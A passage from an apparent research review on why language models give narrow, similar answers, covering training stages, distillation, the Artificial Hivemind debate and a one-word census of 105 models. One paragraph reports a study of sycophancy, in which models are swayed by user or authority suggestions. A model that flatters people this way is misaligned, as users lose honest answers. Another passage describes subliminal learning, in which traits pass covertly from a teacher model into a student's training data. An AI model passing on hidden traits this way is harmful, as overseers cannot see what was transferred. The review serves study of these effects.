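Almost all of Think's loss of variety came at SFT. Instruct also seems to lose more at SFT than at DPO, but its SFT started from the Think model after its SFT, not from the base. Training on broader examples therefore raised variety from 38% to 62%, and DPO then caused the largest drop on this path. SFT can thus widen a model's answers as well as narrow them, depending on the examples, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that it only uncovers habits fixed in the base model.

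The RL-Zero models kept their variety, but they also improved little. On a set of school mathematics problems, they solved 50% to 61% at the first attempt, compared with 56% for the base model, 80% for Instruct and 93% for Think. They may have kept their variety partly because training changed them so little.

Losing variety can also mean making fewer mistakes. When Karouzos and colleagues counted only correct answers, less than 10% of Think's loss of variety remained on one set of programming problems, but 83% remained on a test of following precise instructions. *TMS* (2026) describes a similar trade-off on harder mathematics problems, where SFT raised first-attempt accuracy but sharply reduced the variety of final answers, while RL preserved more of that variety.

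*The Alignment Tax* (Liu, 2026) attributes the loss of diversity to DPO. Liu asked models each factual question ten times and measured the share of questions for which all ten answers were equivalent, judged by their overlap in word pairs. In one line of models, this share rose from 0% in the base model to 1.5% after SFT and 4.0% after DPO. It was only 0.5% in the finished Tülu 3, but in Qwen3-14B it rose from 1.0% in the base model to 28.5% after post-training.

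These results can differ even if the same thing is happening in every model. Suppose a question's most common answer has a probability of 20% in the base model, 70% after SFT and 90% after DPO, and all other answers are rare. Two random answers then match about 4%, 49% and 81% of the time, so SFT appears to cause most of the increase. But ten random answers almost never all match in the base model, and they do so about 3% of the time after SFT and 35% after DPO, so by Liu's measure DPO causes nearly all of the increase.

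This arithmetic is only part of the explanation, because Liu also found that the model's uncertainty at each token fell more during DPO than during SFT. Fine-tuning may have narrowed this line of models less than it narrowed OLMo's Think models.

| Study | What it measures | Where it finds the loss |
|---|---|---|
| Parikh | How common a model's answers are among 105 other models | Mainly SFT |
| Samanta and colleagues | How much random choices depend on the opening phrase | SFT, with some sharpening later |
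| Fortier and colleagues | Embedding similarity of 50 answers to an open-ended question | Already present after SFT (base not compared) |
| Karouzos and colleagues | Distance in meaning between 16 answers | SFT for Think, DPO for Instruct |
| Liu | How often ten answers are all equivalent | DPO |

The result also depends on whether one measures variety in wording or in meaning. On story prompts, Think's score for variety in wording rose from 0.23 to 0.80, while its score for meaning fell from 0.54 to 0.20. Answer length also complicates the comparison, because *From Distributional to Overton Pluralism* finds that one answer from a post-trained model often covers information that a base model would spread over several. A user can then get more variety within each answer even though the answers resemble one another.

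Only Parikh's measure compares a model with other companies' models. The remaining studies mostly measure how much a single model repeats itself, which could increase during SFT even if each company's model came to repeat a different answer.

### How one model's habits reach another

Distillation is the most direct way to give two companies' models the same most likely answers. With enough imitation, a student model's answer probabilities are replaced by its teacher's, whereas a shared reward only raises or lowers the probabilities each model already has. If the two laboratories' models in the earlier example both perfectly imitated a teacher that gives B 90% of the time, the distance between them would fall from 0.30 to 0.

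Parikh found a possible trace of this in replies to the prompt "Pick a word". The most common reply among the 105 models is "serendipity", but the OLMo 3.1 32B base model never gave it in 199 valid answers. After SFT, it was the model's top answer, at 14%. The word appears in only 395 of the 2.15 million SFT examples. In some of these, a model-written imitation of a software tool returns random words, most often "serendipity".

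Nobody has retrained the model without those examples, so they may not be the cause. The word's share also fell to 7% after DPO and 2% after RL, and two smaller models never produced it at any stage. But if the examples are responsible, the model learned another model's habit without any user rewarding it.

Distillation does not always make a model repetitive. According to Parikh, DeepSeek trained its chat model v3-0324 partly on the outputs of its reasoning model R1. The chat model gave the same word all eight times in 35 of the 96 categories. A later model from the same base, v3.2, did so in only 7, although its training history also includes model-written reasoning. The two models differ because of what DeepSeek did after base training, so neither a common base nor distilled data determines how repetitive a model will be.

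A model can pick up some of another model's habits from text that never mentions them. Cloud and colleagues (2025) named this effect subliminal learning. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* (2026) describes their experiment, in which they told a teacher model to be obsessed with cats, for example, and had it continue sequences of numbers. A student model fine-tuned only on those numbers sometimes named the cat as its favourite animal or began replies with "Purrfect!" *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026) reports that the student can also pick up traits related to the teacher's, and that the effects become more specific as training continues.

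Subliminal learning probably does little to make competitors' models alike. Cloud and colleagues reported that it depends on the teacher and student sharing a starting model, and models from different companies usually don't share one. *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact* attributes the effect to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small addition to the weights. The effect could still matter within one company's series of models, or among start-ups that adapt the same open model. Ordinary distillation doesn't require a shared starting model, since any model can be trained to imitate another model's outputs.

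Model-written text on the web reaches everyone. Parikh cites experiments in which training on such text reduced diversity in the first generation. Parikh also cites Shumailov and colleagues' (2024) experiments on model collapse, in which rare content disappeared first. The usual reply is that developers can prevent model collapse by keeping real data in the training set.

A simple calculation shows why that helps. Suppose each new model learns the frequencies of answers from n answers written by the previous model, and let variety be the chance that two random answers differ. On average, each generation multiplies variety by

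1 − 1/n

and an answer that is missing from one sample can never return. With n = 100, about 63% of the variety is gone after 100 generations. Now suppose that each model learns from all the answers so far, starting with 100 written by people. Adding the kth batch of model-written answers multiplies variety by

1 − 1/[n(k + 1)²]

The losses shrink so quickly that they total less than 1%, however many generations follow.

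The calculation accounts only for chance in sampling. Post-trained models also systematically overuse common answers, so the text they add to the data is biased towards those answers. Variety could then keep falling as model-written text makes up a growing share of the data, even if developers never delete anything. Whether models also grow alike depends on whose text they are trained on. Separate chains of models can lose different answers by chance, but models from companies that all train on the same web would tend to lose the same ones.

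### The Platonic representation hypothesis

A more ambitious version of the argument is that good models become alike because they all learn about the same world. Huh and colleagues proposed this in 2024 as the Platonic representation hypothesis. A representation is the list of numbers a neural network computes internally for an input, such as a sentence or a picture. Under the hypothesis, models' representations converge as the models improve, even if the models differ in design, training data or kind of input.

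*Brain-Language Model Alignment* (2025) explains that Huh and colleagues tested this by checking whether models place similar items close together. One way is to find each item's k nearest neighbours in both models and count how many appear on both lists. With n items, two unrelated models would share k/(n − 1) of these neighbours on average, or about 1% for 10 neighbours among 1,000 items.

Other measures compare the whole arrangement of items at once, and their chance level is harder to control. *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) identifies two reasons larger networks can look more alike without being more alike. First, for a fixed number of items, networks with longer lists of numbers get higher scores by chance. Second, researchers often compare every layer of one network with every layer of another and report the best match. Deeper networks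 have more pairs of layers to compare, so their best match is higher by chance alone.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both problems by repeatedly shuffling the items in one network, which removed any real correspondence, and recalculating the score. They counted only similarity above this chance baseline. For measures of the whole arrangement, the rise in similarity with model size largely disappeared. Neighbour lists still agreed well beyond chance, but the distances to those neighbours did not. The networks were therefore converging on which items belong near each other, but not on the overall arrangement.

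Researchers have not settled the matter since. *From Plato to Aristotle* (2026) argues that the correction for choosing the best pair of layers can itself remove the trend, so convergence of the whole arrangement remains open. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the two kinds of measure differ in what they compare, not just in scale. By contrast, *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) calls the evidence for convergence "already overwhelming".

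Two papers question what the similarity means. In *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026), untrained, randomly initialised networks scored 0.864 on a common measure of similarity, while trained ones scored 0.612, so some of the similarity must come from the networks' shared design. The trained models also agreed more in how they represented inputs than in how they reasoned about them. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) adds that models could converge on the same statistics of their data without finding a single underlying reality.

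The hypothesis can explain at most part of mode collapse, because models whose representations make the same answers plausible can still favour different ones. Shared neighbourhoods could be why three base models all link doubt with shadows. But a model that places both "river" and "thief" near "time" still has to choose one, and the base models in Fortier and colleagues' test did not all choose the same one.

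### Earlier users' tastes in the training data

One objection to the view that models are alike before any user meets them is that users' tastes get into the training data much earlier. People who write example answers try to make them helpful and pleasant to read. Many examples now come from models that companies had already trained on human preferences. OLMo 3 Instruct imitates answers from GPT-4 and GPT-4.1, and GPT models judged some of the pairs for its DPO stage. So before it had any users, it had learned indirectly from the people who rated OpenAI's models.

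Even a base model can pick up such tastes if its web text includes chatbots' answers. Fortier and colleagues noticed that Qwen3 began to repeat itself with less prompting than the other base models, and they suggest that its training data may have included more assistant-like text. The phrase "Sure! Happy to help." may work so well because it prompts a base model to continue as a chatbot would.

Sycophancy is an example of a habit that is hard to assign to one stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) measured how strongly suggestions from different sources, such as the user or a professor, swayed models on exam-style questions. The base and released versions agreed on which of two suggestions had more influence in 196 of 200 comparisons, so the ranking was mostly in place before post-training. Post-training made the differences in influence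 several times larger in OLMo 2, Qwen2.5 and Mistral, but not in Llama 3.1.

The objection weakens the claim that learning from users adds little. The stage-by-stage studies show that DPO and RL sometimes change little after SFT, but the SFT examples may already reflect what earlier users and raters liked. None of the studies compares several companies' models before and after training on their own users' reactions, so they can't show how much further such training would change the models.

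Human text must account for some of the likeness, though. Pythia and GPT-Neo were trained on text from before ChatGPT, and their output was already less varied than that text. English speakers also used the phrase "shadow of a doubt" long before chatbots could have spread it.

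## How alike open-ended answers from different models are

Researchers can measure how alike finished models are, without knowing why, by putting the same open-ended questions to many models and comparing the answers. In *Artificial Hivemind*, the best-known attempt, Jiang and colleagues concluded that different companies' models produce strikingly similar text. In September 2026, Schaeffer and colleagues re-examined three of the study's central results and argued that those results don't establish this. Both groups find that models favour a few answers, but they disagree about how similar two answers must be for the similarity to be meaningful.

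### What the Artificial Hivemind study did

To get questions that people really ask, Jiang and colleagues started with 37,426 short English requests from WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. They had GPT-4o sort the requests by whether they allow more than one good answer, which left 26,070 open-ended ones. About 58% of these called for creative writing and 15% for brainstorming, though a request could belong to several categories.

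The researchers put 100 of the requests to more than 70 models and reported on 25 in detail. Each model answered each request 50 times at temperature 1, with a setting that excludes the least likely tokens (those in the last 10% of the probability). An embedding model from OpenAI then turned every answer into a vector. The similarity of two answers with vectors u and v is the cosine of the angle between them:

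cos(u, v) = u · v / (|u| |v|)

This score is 1 when the vectors point in the same direction and close to 0 when the texts are unrelated. Answers to different requests scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

When one model answered the same request repeatedly, the average similarity between its answers exceeded 0.8 in 79% of cases. The average similarity between answers from two different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82. DeepSeek-V3's average was 0.82 with a Qwen model from Alibaba and 0.81 with OpenAI's GPT-4o.

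Some answers also shared exact phrases. When asked to describe a range of slim iPhone cases with bold designs, both DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o wrote "Elevate your iPhone with our" and "with bold, eye-catching". Two Qwen models gave the same motto for a social media page: "Empower Your Journey: Unlock Success, Build Wealth, Transform Yourself." These examples are weaker evidence than they look. The user had asked for a motto about success, wealth and self-help, and the motto covers those topics in that order. The two Qwen models also come from the same company.

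The study's most famous example is a request for a metaphor about time. Jiang and colleagues plotted 50 answers from each of 25 models and described two clusters, a large one around "time is a river" and a smaller one around "time is a weaver". They warned that a developer who combines several models, or trains a new model on several others' outputs, may get much less variety than expected.

### Reward models on contested answers

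*Artificial Hivemind* also tests whether reward models give similar scores to answers that are equally good. People rated single answers 18,750 times and compared pairs of answers 12,500 times, with 25 people assessing each item. The researchers compared these assessments with scores from six reward models and four judge models, and with how predictable each answer was to 56 language models.

The scores followed the average human judgement less closely when answers were similar in quality or when people disagreed about them. Jiang and colleagues argue that reward models give unequal scores to answers that people like equally, so training makes one of them too common. This fits the mathematics of training with a weak KL penalty, which turns small gaps in reward into large gaps in how often a model gives each answer.

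But some of the drop would occur even if the reward models were no worse at judging these answers. Suppose a reward model's score is an answer's true quality plus a random error with a standard deviation of 0.5. If quality has a standard deviation of 1, the correlation between score and quality is 0.89. Among answers so similar that quality has a standard deviation of only 0.3, the correlation is 0.51, even though the errors are the same size. Disagreement among raters also lowers the correlation, because an average of 25 widely scattered ratings is less precise than an average of 25 similar ones.

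The result therefore confirms that reward models make errors large enough to matter when comparing good answers. This mechanism would make models converge only if different companies' reward models made the same errors, which the result doesn't show.

### One dominant image for time

Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI for metaphors about time and eleven other topics. Jiang and colleagues also shared the answers from 43 of their original models with these critics, who could then check their own conclusions on both sets of answers.

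The chart with two clusters shows embeddings flattened to two dimensions, which captured only 25% to 41% of the variation in the new data. Answers that are far apart in the full space can therefore look close together on such a chart. Three standard clustering methods, applied to the full embeddings or to versions with many more than two dimensions, found between 4 and 52 clusters per topic in the new answers and between 4 and 44 in the original answers about time. The wide range suggests that the number of clusters depends mostly on the method, but none of the methods found two clusters at their main settings.

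As a more direct check, the critics had Claude Fable 5, a language model from Anthropic, record what each answer compared time to.

| Image | 750 answers from 15 newer models | 2,150 answers from 43 original models |
|---|---|---|
| River | 80.5% | 90.2% |
| Sculptor | 18.4% | No more than 4.5% |
| Thief or pickpocket | 16.4% | 4.5% |
| Weaver | 13.6% | 3.3% |

The columns can total more than 100% because some answers contain several images. Besides these four, the newer models compared time to fire, money, trains, glaciers and many rarer things. Schaeffer and colleagues describe the pattern as one dominant image with a long tail of others. The weaver is a minor image in both sets, so the original description of two clusters was wrong.

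The correction does little to make the models look more varied. Much of the tail comes from 132 answers that list several metaphors for the user to choose from. Five of the 15 models wrote most of these answers. Of the 37 images in the new data, 26 appear only in such lists. Among the 617 answers that give only one metaphor, 85.1% use the river, and the effective number of images is 1.86. Two equally common images would give 2, so by this measure the models are slightly more concentrated than the two-cluster description implied.

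The critics still think the rare images matter for increasing variety, because a better prompt may draw out images that models already produce occasionally under an ordinary one. Rewording the request did raise the measured variety, but the critics didn't test whether every model can produce the same rare images.

Time was also an unrepresentative topic. The critics chose all twelve topics before collecting any answers. Time had the least varied answers when they compared each model's answers with one another, and the third least varied when they pooled all models' answers. In a separate analysis, a model labelled the core idea of each answer, and the most common idea for a topic accounted for about 48% of the answers it could classify. Anyone who generalises from the answers about time would therefore overestimate how repetitive models are on other topics.

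### Why a similarity score needs a null

Two metaphors about time would have similar embeddings even if two people wrote them independently, so the scores mean little without a null, the level expected if models did not converge. Jiang and colleagues used the similarity of answers to different requests as their null. In Schaeffer and colleagues' replication, such pairs had a median similarity of about 0.11, and a score of 0.8 was higher than 99.95% of them. But answers from any writers who stay on topic would score above this null. A fairer null would be the similarity of answers to the same request that express different ideas, such as one metaphor of time as a river and another of time as a thief.

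The critics found such pairs among the original models' answers in two ways. For 15 requests, Claude Fable 5 labelled the core idea of each answer. For 50 requests, a clustering program grouped the answers by embedding, and the critics compared answers from different groups. The second method is partly circular, because it uses the same embeddings to separate the answers and to score them, but the two methods gave similar medians.

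| Pairs of answers | Median similarity | Above 0.7 | Above 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Different requests | 0.11 | – | 0.05% |
| Same request, different labelled ideas | 0.703 | 54% | 20% |
| Same request, different clusters | 0.723 | 61% | 32% |
| Same request, original study's figures | – | 81% | 61.2% |

Between a fifth and a third of the answer pairs with different ideas score above 0.8, so a score that high doesn't mean two answers say the same thing. But the pairs in the original study exceed that score 1.9 to 3.1 times as often. Schaeffer and colleagues accept that some convergence remains after the stricter comparison.

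The remaining effect can be turned into a rough estimate of how often ideas repeat. Let s be the share of pairs that express the same idea, and f the share of different-idea pairs above 0.8. Even if every same-idea pair scored above 0.8, the total share above it would be

s + (1 − s) f

For this to reach 61.2%, s must be at least 43% when f is 32%, and at least 52% when f is 20%. So if the two sets of answers are comparable, at least about half of the pairs repeat an idea.

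However, the 61.2% comes from repeated answers by the same model, generated with a sampling method called min-p, so it is evidence that individual models repeat themselves and doesn't show that different companies' models converge. Jiang and colleagues also seem to have calculated it from averages for each model and request, although they call the figures pairs. Averages vary less than single pairs, so the 61.2% is only roughly comparable to the critics' figures.

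Average similarity between answers from different models ranges from 0.71 to 0.82. The lower end is barely above the medians for answers with different ideas, but the upper end is clearly higher. This comparison is also rough because the sets of models and requests differ, but it suggests that convergence between models is much weaker than it appeared against the original null.

Two answers can also share an idea but have low embedding similarity. For the newer models' metaphors about time, the average similarity between answers from different models is about 0.69, estimated from the spread within models (0.144) and across the pool (0.301). That is below 0.8, and even below the medians for pairs of answers with different ideas. Yet in nearly two-thirds of the pairs from different models, both answers compare time to a river. Schaeffer and colleagues also found that similarity was only a modest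 guide to whether two answers expressed the same idea.

*Artificial Hivemind* also measures similarity without a fixed threshold. For each request, Jiang and colleagues pooled all 1,250 answers from 25 models, picked the 50 most similar, and counted how many models had written them. The average was about 8. The count would be 1 if the models were completely distinct, and the critics calculated that it would be about 22 if similarity revealed nothing about which model wrote an answer. The models therefore overlap but remain partly distinguishable. Nobody knows what the count would be for 25 people who each answered 50 times.

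The lack of human answers for comparison affects the whole dispute. People have compared time to a river since antiquity, so a crowd of human writers might favour that metaphor as well. Even identical answers don't necessarily indicate mode collapse, since many people would complete "as busy as a" with the same word. Schaeffer and colleagues tried to collect human answers from paid online workers, but left those answers out because they suspected that language models had written most of them.

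The critics say they haven't resolved whether the Hivemind is real, and they don't claim that models' answers are diverse. Their stricter null also consists of text by models, so comparing answers against it could miss a writing style that all models share. On the original measure of within-model repetition, the newer models they tested averaged 0.805, about the same as the older ones. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that the contrast between river and weaver may be too simple and that embeddings may not capture all creative variation.

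### Comparisons with people

Human answers do exist for more structured tasks. In *We're Different, We're the Same*, Wenger and Kenett (2025) gave three standard creativity tests to 102 people and seven models from different companies. In the Alternative Uses Test, participants list creative uses for an object such as a fork. In Forward Flow, they are given a word and write a chain of up to 20 more, each following from the last. In the Divergent Association Task, they name ten nouns that are as unrelated as possible.

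The researchers scored originality and variability. Originality is how far one participant's answers are from the prompt or from one another. Variability is the average distance between different participants' answers, calculated as 1 minus their cosine similarity, so a higher number means a more varied group.

| Test | Originality: models | Originality: people | Variability: models | Variability: people |
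|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alternative Uses | 0.711 | 0.696 | 0.459 | 0.738 |
| Forward Flow | 0.603 | 0.637 | 0.534 | 0.835 |
| Divergent Association | 0.801 | 0.753 | 0.665 | 0.819 |

A model's answers were about as original as a person's, but different models' answers were far more alike than different people's. A user who sees only one model's list of uses for a fork can't notice this, because each list looks creative. *Are LLMs becoming similarly creative?* (2026) cites a later example from the Divergent Association Task, in which "ocean" appeared in more than 90% of models' lists.

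Models often phrase their answers alike, which could make their ideas seem more similar than they are. Wenger and Kenett repeated the comparison using only the one-word answers from the Alternative Uses Test. Variability rose to 0.708 for models and 0.850 for people, so the gap shrank from 0.28 to 0.14. Format may explain part of the original gap, but a clear difference remained. Telling the models to be bold and original, and promising $200 for the highest score, raised their variability on the full test from 0.459 to 0.576, still well below the human figure.

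Using models from different companies added surprisingly little variability. On a longer list of objects, five models from Meta's Llama family scored 0.441, compared with 0.445 for the seven unrelated models. But with so few models, the test could easily miss a modest difference. All the models date from 2024 or earlier, so these figures can't show how today's models compare with people.

To guard against AI-written answers in the human sample, the researchers removed 12 of their 114 recruits as suspected bots and compared the rest with people who took the same tests in person before chatbots were common. The two groups gave similarly varied answers.

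In *The Multilingual Artificial Hivemind*, Davey, Adelöw and colleagues (2026) compared models with people on ordinary requests. They chose prompts with at least three human answers from OpenAssistant2, a collection of conversations written by volunteers, taking 30 in each of 13 languages. They then generated 50 answers to every prompt from each of 23 models with publicly available weights. They used the same sampling settings and embedding model as Jiang and colleagues.

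Two answers had an average similarity of 0.857 when they came from the same model, 0.750 when they came from two different models, and 0.657 when they came from two different people. Using two different models instead of one closed a little over half of the gap between a single model and a group of people. Of the 253 pairs of models, 245 were more alike than the people were. The other eight all included one of two very small models that often produced incoherent text outside English, which lowered their similarity without making them creative.

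This is the closest available test of whether models are more alike than people on open-ended requests, and it supports the claim that different models answer alike. The average similarity for humans is even lower than the critics' medians of 0.70 to 0.72 for models' answers with different ideas. The prompts and languages differ, but we would expect this gap if models share a style that makes their answers similar even when their ideas are not.

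Answer length could also produce this pattern. The models' answers averaged 2,337 characters and the human ones 585, and two long answers are more likely to cover the same points. Davey and colleagues checked this for within-model repetition by cutting every answer to 500 characters and measuring similarity with a second embedding model and with shared letter sequences. Repetition remained well above the human level on both measures. They didn't repeat the comparison between different models with shortened answers or another embedding model, so the gap of 0.093 for different models is less certain than the gap of 0.200 for a single model.

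Models were more alike than people in 12 of the 13 languages. The exception was Basque, in which models are less fluent. Across the other languages too, a model that translated better into a language tended to be more repetitive in it, relative to people. If that relationship is causal, variety in smaller languages could fall as models learn them better. But Davey and colleagues didn't manipulate fluency, and ten of their 13 languages are European.

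### A comparison with web search

If a model's factual answers lack variety, someone who uses it to learn about the Berlin Wall may never come across facts that a few web pages would have mentioned. *What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured how many different claims models make about 155 topics, including historical events and public figures from 12 countries.

For each topic, the study tested 27 models with 200 prompts, such as a request for an essay. Another model split the 1.7 million answers into 70 million claims, and a program grouped claims that implied each other. The variety score for each model and topic is the effective number of different claims, calculated from their entropy.

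When samples are the same size, a sample from a varied model misses more of that model's rare claims than a sample from a repetitive one. The researchers corrected for this by estimating how much of each model's full range of claims its sample covered, then shrinking the samples until all models had equal coverage.

Newer models scored higher for diversity than older ones in three of the four families tested, with the largest gains for Google's Gemma 3 and OpenAI's GPT-5. Alibaba's Qwen was the exception. Smaller models made more varied claims than larger ones. Wright and colleagues suspect that large models memorise more and so narrow their answers to familiar material. Giving a model text from web pages before it answered raised the average score by about 70%.

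Every model still scored below a simple web search. The first 40 or so Google results for a topic averaged 3,110, compared with 2,621 for GPT-5, the highest-scoring model. The true gap is probably larger, because the researchers could not fully correct the search results for missed rare claims. This compares many human authors with a single model, but readers face the same choice when they decide whether to search the web or ask a model.

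These gains don't necessarily contradict the finding that newer models repeat themselves as much as older ones, because the two results concern different tasks. Schaeffer and colleagues made the same request for a short metaphor 50 times, while Wright and colleagues used 200 different prompts and counted details in long answers. A newer model might know and mention more facts about the Berlin Wall but still keep comparing time to a river.

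In *On Epistemic Diversity in Large Language Models*, Kirsten, Krämer and Zafar (2026) tested leading models in two domains and found that they often returned to a small set of standard answers, even when many others were valid.

Wright and colleagues' main score measures variety within each model, so it can't show whether models are becoming more or less like one another. If every company's model learned the same additional facts, all the scores would rise while the models remained just as alike. One result suggests a shared bias. When the researchers combined all the models' claims about topics from eight countries and matched them with Wikipedia, the claims reflected the English edition significantly better than the local-language one for five countries, and the local edition wasn't significantly better represented for any of the eight. However, all the prompts were in English, so the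 models might draw on different sources when people ask in their own language.

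## What one-word answers from 105 models show

The One-Word Census, which Parikh also used to follow models through their training stages, avoids Schaeffer and colleagues' dispute with the Artificial Hivemind study over similarity scores. Its answers are single words, so a program can check whether they are identical without relying on an embedding model or a threshold.

### How the census works

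The first two versions of Parikh's study tested 44 models with 31 prompts. The October 2026 version uses 96 prompts to test 105 models from more than twenty companies, ranging from GPT-3.5 to GPT-6.1. Ninety-five of the prompts ask for a member of a category, such as a cheese, a painter or a virtue, and the other is "Pick a word." Each prompt ends with "Reply with one word only", and each model answers it eight times at temperature 1, each time in a new conversation with no other instructions. A program then merges plurals and spelling variants and counts exact matches.

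One-word answers prevent wordiness and formatting from being mistaken for unusual content. In a pilot study, Parikh measured longer answers with embeddings, and the model Ernie 4.5 seemed to have the most unusual content because of its wordiness and formatting. Its one-word answers are more conventional than those of most models.

The one-word rule could itself make models agree, so Parikh repeated the prompts without it and recorded the first answer in each reply. Oak's share was 95% without the rule and 94% with it. The rule made more difference for names. Models mostly chose Picasso as their painter with the rule, but most often chose Vincent van Gogh without it. The ranking of models from conventional to unusual also changed (the rank correlation was 0.58). The census is therefore a better guide to which answers models share than to how unusual a given model would be in longer replies.

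Parikh calculates surprisal, the measure of how unusual an answer is, as

s(a) = −log₂ [(n + 1) / (N + V)]

where n is how many of the other models' answers match answer a, N is how many answers those models gave in total, and V is the number of different answers. Adding 1 to n keeps the score finite when no other model gave the answer.

With eight answers from each of 104 other models, N is 832. If the models name 20 different trees, a tree with a 95% share scores 0.11 bits, and one that no other model named scores about 9.7 bits.

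A model's overall score is the average over all its answers, so very different patterns of answers can produce the same score. A model that answers "oak" seven times and gives a unique tree once averages about 1.3 bits for trees. In a category with less agreement, a model would get about the same score by always giving an answer with a 40% share.

### Shared favourites and shared second choices

| Prompt | Most common answer | Share of all answers |
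|---|---|---|
| Name a desert | Sahara | 99% |
| Name a tree | Oak | 95% |
| Name a tool | Hammer | 95% |
| Name a flower | Rose | 92% |
| Pick a word | Serendipity | 46% |
| Name a gemstone | Diamond | 30% |
| Name a virtue | Honesty | 23% |

For 28 of the 96 prompts, one answer made up at least 80% of responses. The median share of the top answer across prompts was 58%. Models agreed least on categories with no obvious typical member, such as virtues, reptiles and smells.

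"Serendipity" is the most striking result, because any English word would have been acceptable. Models gave it in 372 of 816 answers, while the next most common word, "apple", appeared only 44 times. In an earlier panel, 27 of 44 models said "serendipity" at least once in four tries (Parikh, *Low-Cost Assays for Measuring Model Behavior Across Vendors and Releases*, 2026). The 87 models from major companies gave the word in 49% of their answers, compared with 28% for the other 18, so small and unusual models don't explain the result.

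When models don't give the most common answer, they mostly agree on a replacement. Tesla made up 95% of the inventors other than Edison, mustard 91% of the condiments other than ketchup, and mango 77% of the fruits other than apple. Some of these percentages are based on few answers, though. Broccoli made up 83% of the vegetables other than carrot, but carrot took 92% of all vegetable answers, so about seven models that always said "broccoli" could account for its share.

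The favourite was the word most common in text, among the answers models gave, in only 14 of the 96 categories. "Potato" occurs about three times as often in text as "carrot", but it made up only 4 of 828 answers. "Serendipity" ranks 113th in frequency among the 122 words models picked. If models had picked words in proportion to their frequency in text, the favourite would have averaged 12% of answers, but it averaged 63%.

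This test measures only how common a word is in general. "Oak" may be far more common in sentences that give an example of a tree, which a count of single words can't show. Word frequency also has some influence, since more common words tended to be more frequent answers in 82 of 95 categories.

The divergence between models can't exceed the entropy of their pooled answers, so it has to be small when the pool is this concentrated. If oak makes up 95% of the answers and ten other trees split the rest equally, the divergence is at most 0.45 bits. It would be 6.7 bits if each of the 105 models always named a tree that no other model named.

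Some other one-word questions divide models much more. Bruckner (2026), in *One Token Is Enough*, asked 165 models for things such as a random number, a random city or a favourite colour, in English, Russian, Chinese and Arabic. The median share for a model's most common answer was 71%, but different models often favoured different answers. When asked for a number from 1 to 100, Qwen3-Max always said 42, while Claude Sonnet 5 favoured 47 and Llama 3.3 favoured 53. The median divergence between two models was 0.49 bits, about half the maximum for a pair, compared with 0.08 bits between two halves of the same model's answers. From these answers alone, Bruckner could identify a model's family 59.5% of the time, compared with 18.4% by chance.

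Most English speakers would recognise oak as a typical tree, but no number from 1 to 100 is typical in the same way, and each model seems to develop its own habit when picking one.

Reasoning settings may also explain part of the contrast. Bruckner switched off reasoning and left out models that can't run without it. Across the 25 models Parikh tested both ways, average surprisal was 1.54 bits with default settings and 2.10 bits with reasoning off, so reasoning makes answers more conventional.

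### How people answer the same questions

Exact matching still needs a null, because people also tend to think of the same trees. Psychologists measure this with category norms, which show how often people name each member of a category. According to *Updated Australian category norms for neuropsychological and cognitive testing*, the most widely used set dates from 1969, when Battig and Montague collected answers from 442 American students. Parikh used a 2004 update of that set and counted each person's first answer. Twenty of the update's categories also appear in the census.

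The most common answer in a category made up an average of 69% of models' answers and 36% of people's. For example, 31% of people named oak as their first tree. Models' answers were more concentrated than people's in 18 of the 20 categories. Models also rarely gave some answers that many people think of. Orange was the first fruit for 14% of people, but models named it in only 3 of 828 answers.

Countries were the clearest exception. About 66% of people named the United States, where they lived. Models named it twice in 820 answers and spread their choices across Japan, France, Canada and others. Models have no home country to think of first, so this variety is weak evidence of how inventive they are.

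People listed as many examples as they could, while models gave one word at a time. Someone asked for a single tree might choose a less obvious one, but nobody tested this. Six categories also had different wording in the norms, so for those Parikh used the norms' wording with 44 models. Wording can matter, since models chose diamond 30% of the time when asked for a gemstone and 88% of the time when asked for a precious stone.

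Each model gave eight answers and each person gave one, but this doesn't bias the comparison of averages. Drawing one answer at random from each model would, on average, produce the same shares as counting all eight.

Parikh also gave each model one vote in each of 14 categories, for its most frequent answer. The most popular answer then took 75% of models' votes, compared with 34% of people's answers, and the effective number of answers was 2.2 for models and 8.9 for people. These figures exaggerate the difference somewhat, so the original 69% is fairer. If every model said "oak" 60% of the time and "maple" the rest of the time, oak would win every vote even though 40% of answers were "maple".

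The people were American undergraduates. *Category production norms for 117 concrete and abstract categories* reports differences between Britain and the United States and between British generations, and *Category norms with a cross-sectional sample of adults in the United States* provides newer norms from 246 people of different age groups. A broader group would probably have given more varied answers, widening the gap between people and models. But models agree more than usual on the 20 shared categories, so the gap may be smaller for questions without a standard answer.

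### Conventional and unusual models

Scores range from 1.00 bits for Claude Opus 4.5, the most conventional model, to 5.30 for Microsoft's Phi-4. Each extra bit means a model's answers are, on average, half as common among the other models.

| Kind of model | Number | Average surprisal (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Tuned for personas or by online communities | 6 | 2.50 |
| Small open models | 11 | 2.33 |
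| Chinese companies' models | 27 | 1.59 |
| Models for businesses | 7 | 1.56 |
| Leading US companies' models | 53 | 1.54 |

The remaining model, Sonar, searches the web and scores 2.03. The most conventional models are heavily post-trained assistants from large companies, while the most unusual had light post-training or were trained to play characters. This fits the idea that post-training makes models more alike, but the groups also differ in size and age, so the averages can't isolate the effect of post-training.

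Unusual answers aren't always valid. Answers that no other model gave made up 32% of Phi-4's total. Parikh examined 22 of these and found that 15 were valid, such as "pectolite" for a mineral. Most of the other seven didn't fit the category, such as "barometer" for a type of weather.

Many of the unusual models have conventional favourites but give them less often. Parikh repeated the census at temperature 0, a setting at which a model should always write its most probable token. WizardLM-2's score fell from 3.04 bits to 0.94, the lowest of all. Claude Fable 5, by contrast, has unusual favourites. It said "gouda" for a cheese and "mango" for a fruit in all eight runs at temperature 1. Someone who repeats a question will therefore see a range of answers from WizardLM-2 but keep getting the same one from Claude Fable 5, though it will often differ from the answer other assistants give.

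The temperature test worked for only 58 of the 105 models. Changing the temperature seemed to have no effect on the others, including all the Claude models and every GPT model since GPT-5, so the census can't show whether their narrowness comes from training or from the way companies run them.

### What the format leaves out

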